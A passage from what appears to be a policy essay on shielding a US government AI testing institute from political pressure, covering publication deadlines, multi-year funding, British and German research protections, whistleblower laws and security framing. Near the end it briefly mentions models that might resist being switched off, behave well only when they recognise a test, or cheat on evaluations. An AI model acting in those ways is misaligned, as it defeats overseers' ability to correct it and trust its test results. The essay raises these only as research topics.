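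Congress could instead require the Senate to confirm the director, which would make it harder to appoint someone unqualified. But confirmation might lengthen vacancies, and the institute already has an acting head.

### Publication deadlines and multi-year money

Rules about procedure may be safer than rules about people. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. Congress could, for example, require the institute to publish a summary of each evaluation within 90 days of finishing it. An official who wanted to delay a summary would have to give a congressional committee a specific security reason in writing. The summary could leave out details that would help an attacker.

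A publication deadline lets outsiders know when a report is late. It also protects the director, who can tell a superior that the law requires publication by that date. But deadlines need enforcement. American law has long required the sponsors of many clinical trials to report their results within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in 2020 that only 41 percent of more than 4,200 such trials had met the deadline, and regulators had not fined anyone for missing it. An official could also avoid a publication rule by not testing a model, so the law would have to list which models the institute must evaluate.

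When an agency has to spend its budget within a year, officials can freeze the money until little time remains to spend it, as they did with the CDC's firearm research funds in 2025. Funding that lasts three or five years is less vulnerable to this tactic, and it also allows an institute to offer its staff longer contracts.

Congress can cancel multi-year funding it has already approved. For decades it funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead, partly to shield the corporation from political pressure. In July 2025 Republicans in Congress, who accused public broadcasters of bias, cancelled $1.1 billion that the corporation was due to receive over the next two years, and it closed. Multi-year funding therefore protects better against an administration acting alone than against one whose party also controls Congress.

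### Arm's-length funding in Britain and Germany

Arm's-length funding stops ministers from choosing individual projects. In Britain this is called the Haldane principle, after Viscount Haldane, who chaired a 1918 inquiry into the organization of government. The historian David Edgerton has argued that politicians invented the principle in the 1960s and credited it to Haldane. Parliament put the principle into law in 2017. Ministers decide how much money goes to UK Research and Innovation, the main public funding body, and can set broad priorities. When they use these powers, they must "have regard to" the principle that decisions on individual proposals are best made after experts have judged their quality and likely impact.

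The American order of August 2025 gives political appointees the role that the British law tries to deny to ministers. But the British law only requires ministers to "have regard to" the principle, so a minister who has considered it may still have room to depart from it. The principle also covers only research proposals. In October 2023 the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, publicly complained about the social media posts of academics advising the funding body on equality. The body suspended the advisory group, then investigated and cleared its members. Donelan withdrew her accusation that one of them had supported Hamas, and the government paid £15,000 in damages. Although no minister had interfered with a grant, academics had learned that they could lose an official role over a social media post.

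The UK institute is outside this system because its staff do not apply for grants. The arm's-length body the government proposed in 2024 would give the institute's research some of the same distance from ministers.

Article 5 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, declares that research and teaching are free. Scholars can go to court if the state violates this right. In 1973 the Constitutional Court ruled that professors must have the decisive vote in university bodies that decide on research. Changing the article requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament, so a new government with only a simple majority cannot remove it.

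Constitutional rights help against a government that obeys courts, but they did not protect science in 1933. The German constitution of 1919 had also declared science free. In March 1933, however, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws that broke the constitution. The cabinet used this power to pass the civil service law two weeks later.

The modern article faced a milder test in 2024, after more than a thousand academics signed a letter criticizing the police clearance of a pro-Palestinian protest camp in Berlin. Officials in the federal research ministry discussed whether they could cut the signatories' grants. When journalists published the emails, the minister removed the senior official she held responsible, and nobody lost a grant. Publicity protected the academics faster than a lawsuit would have, though the constitution gave the critics a clear standard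 to cite.

### Integrity policies, whistleblowers and copies of data

Integrity policies forbid officials from altering or suppressing findings for political reasons. They block pressure within an agency, which budget laws and funding rules don't address, but an agency head can usually rewrite the policies. Canada's scientists have a stronger version in their union contracts.

Enforcement is the main weakness of integrity policies. In September 2019 Trump said that a hurricane threatened Alabama, and the local weather office told residents that it did not. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which like NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, then issued an unsigned statement rejecting the office's correction. An outside panel found in 2020 that the agency's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated its integrity policy, but he kept his job, and in 2025 Trump chose him to lead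 the agency again.

Whistleblower laws protect employees who reveal such pressure. Since 2012 American law has expressly covered federal employees who disclose the censorship of research, if they reasonably believe that it breaks the law or creates a serious danger. An employee who suffers retaliation can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. But Trump dismissed one of its members early in 2025, and for about six months the board had too few members to decide cases. A tester may take classified findings only to certain recipients, such as an inspector general. If the US institute's cyber evaluations become classified, its staff will find it harder to warn the public lawfully.

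Copies held elsewhere protect past work from deletion. In February 2025 Harvard Law School's library released copies of more than 311,000 datasets from the US government's data site, with digital signatures that let users check for alterations. Soviet geneticists had no such backup for the laboratory strains they lost in 1948. However, copies don't replace the collection of new data, and AI evaluations are harder to preserve than weather records. An outside archive can keep the test questions, software and published scores, but usually not the model, which belongs to the company and is needed to repeat the test. Testing institutes in other countries can preserve some of the skills as well as the records.

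### The case against insulating experts

All these safeguards take power from elected officials, and there are good arguments for leaving it with them. Taxpayers pay for the research but cannot vote out a review panel. Experts may share assumptions that outsiders would question. They can also misuse their independence, as the CDC did when it helped pay for an anti-gun newsletter. An AI institute's findings could cost companies billions of dollars or slow a technology that voters want. The Supreme Court's majority in *Slaughter* argued on constitutional grounds that power must be traceable to someone the public elected.

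The argument is especially strong in AI safety because the field is small and a few donors support much of it. Protecting the field from politicians would not prevent groupthink among researchers who rely on the same donors. Tallinn's stated priorities, for example, include speed limits and off-switches for AI. Those are legitimate aims for a donor, but a sceptical senator may fairly ask whether researchers who depend on such donors would report that a danger had been exaggerated.

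Evidence on expert review is mixed. In a 2015 study of more than 130,000 funded NIH grants, Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that projects with better review scores produced more citations and patents. In a 2018 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 NIH applications and found almost no agreement between reviewers of the same application. Experts can probably tell strong proposals from weak ones on average, but their choice between two good ones may be close to random. This leaves room for elected officials to set priorities, but does not show that a political appointee would choose better than experts.

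A legislature can also hold an institute accountable without controlling its results. It can set the institute's budget and subjects, audit its spending, question its director in public and order an independent team to repeat a disputed test. These powers let elected officials catch bias or waste. Publication helps too, since neither Congress nor voters can hold testers to account for reports they never see.

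The hardest decisions depend on both evidence and values. Suppose testers find that a model raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 1 percent to 3 percent. Experts should produce those numbers, but they have no special authority to decide whether the benefits of releasing the model justify the added danger. Insulation from politics is therefore easier to defend for measuring the risk than for deciding whether to release the model. The US institute has no power over releases, so the usual objection to unelected regulators applies to it only weakly.

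### Party ties and the language of security

Researchers can also try to make their field a less attractive target by keeping research separate from campaigning, seeking allies in both parties and describing their work in words that neither side dislikes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, now consults an outside panel on disputed grants. The panel includes the Center for AI Safety and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, but it cannot veto a grant.

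Researchers who try to stay neutral may withhold policy recommendations that their evidence supports. For example, a researcher who finds that voluntary tests miss serious flaws may reasonably conclude that tests should be compulsory, and staying silent to avoid looking partisan would be a chilling effect. One solution is to publish the finding and the recommendation separately so that critics of the policy can still use the data, although this will not satisfy someone who objects to the finding itself.

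Security language has helped the US institute keep political support. When the administration dropped "safety" from the institute's name in 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed the focus on security and asked for more resources (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The House bill's wording changed in a similar way. According to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*, the 2024 version aimed for leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The 2026 draft removed the quoted words but kept the rest of the phrase, and every committee member who voted supported the bill.

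An official could still use the narrower wording to exclude research on a danger until that danger is obvious. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* states that the center's evaluations of national security risks will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A tester can demonstrate that a model writes working attack code, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a future model would resist being switched off, or that a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test.

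So far the exclusion has been incomplete. The same NIST page links to the institute's research on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a standard problem in AI safety research. The House committee also added several subjects to its bill by voice vote, including how models work internally and whether AI systems can do AI research on their own. Congress may be willing to support much of the field's technical work if it is presented as security work.

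Research topics that don't involve an enemy or a weapon have fared worse. Foushee withdrew an amendment that would have added child safety assessments, and the institute had already dropped fairness from its partner agreement. If public support comes to depend on relevance to security, researchers who study bias in hiring models or the effects of chatbots on children will need other funders, however good their evidence is.
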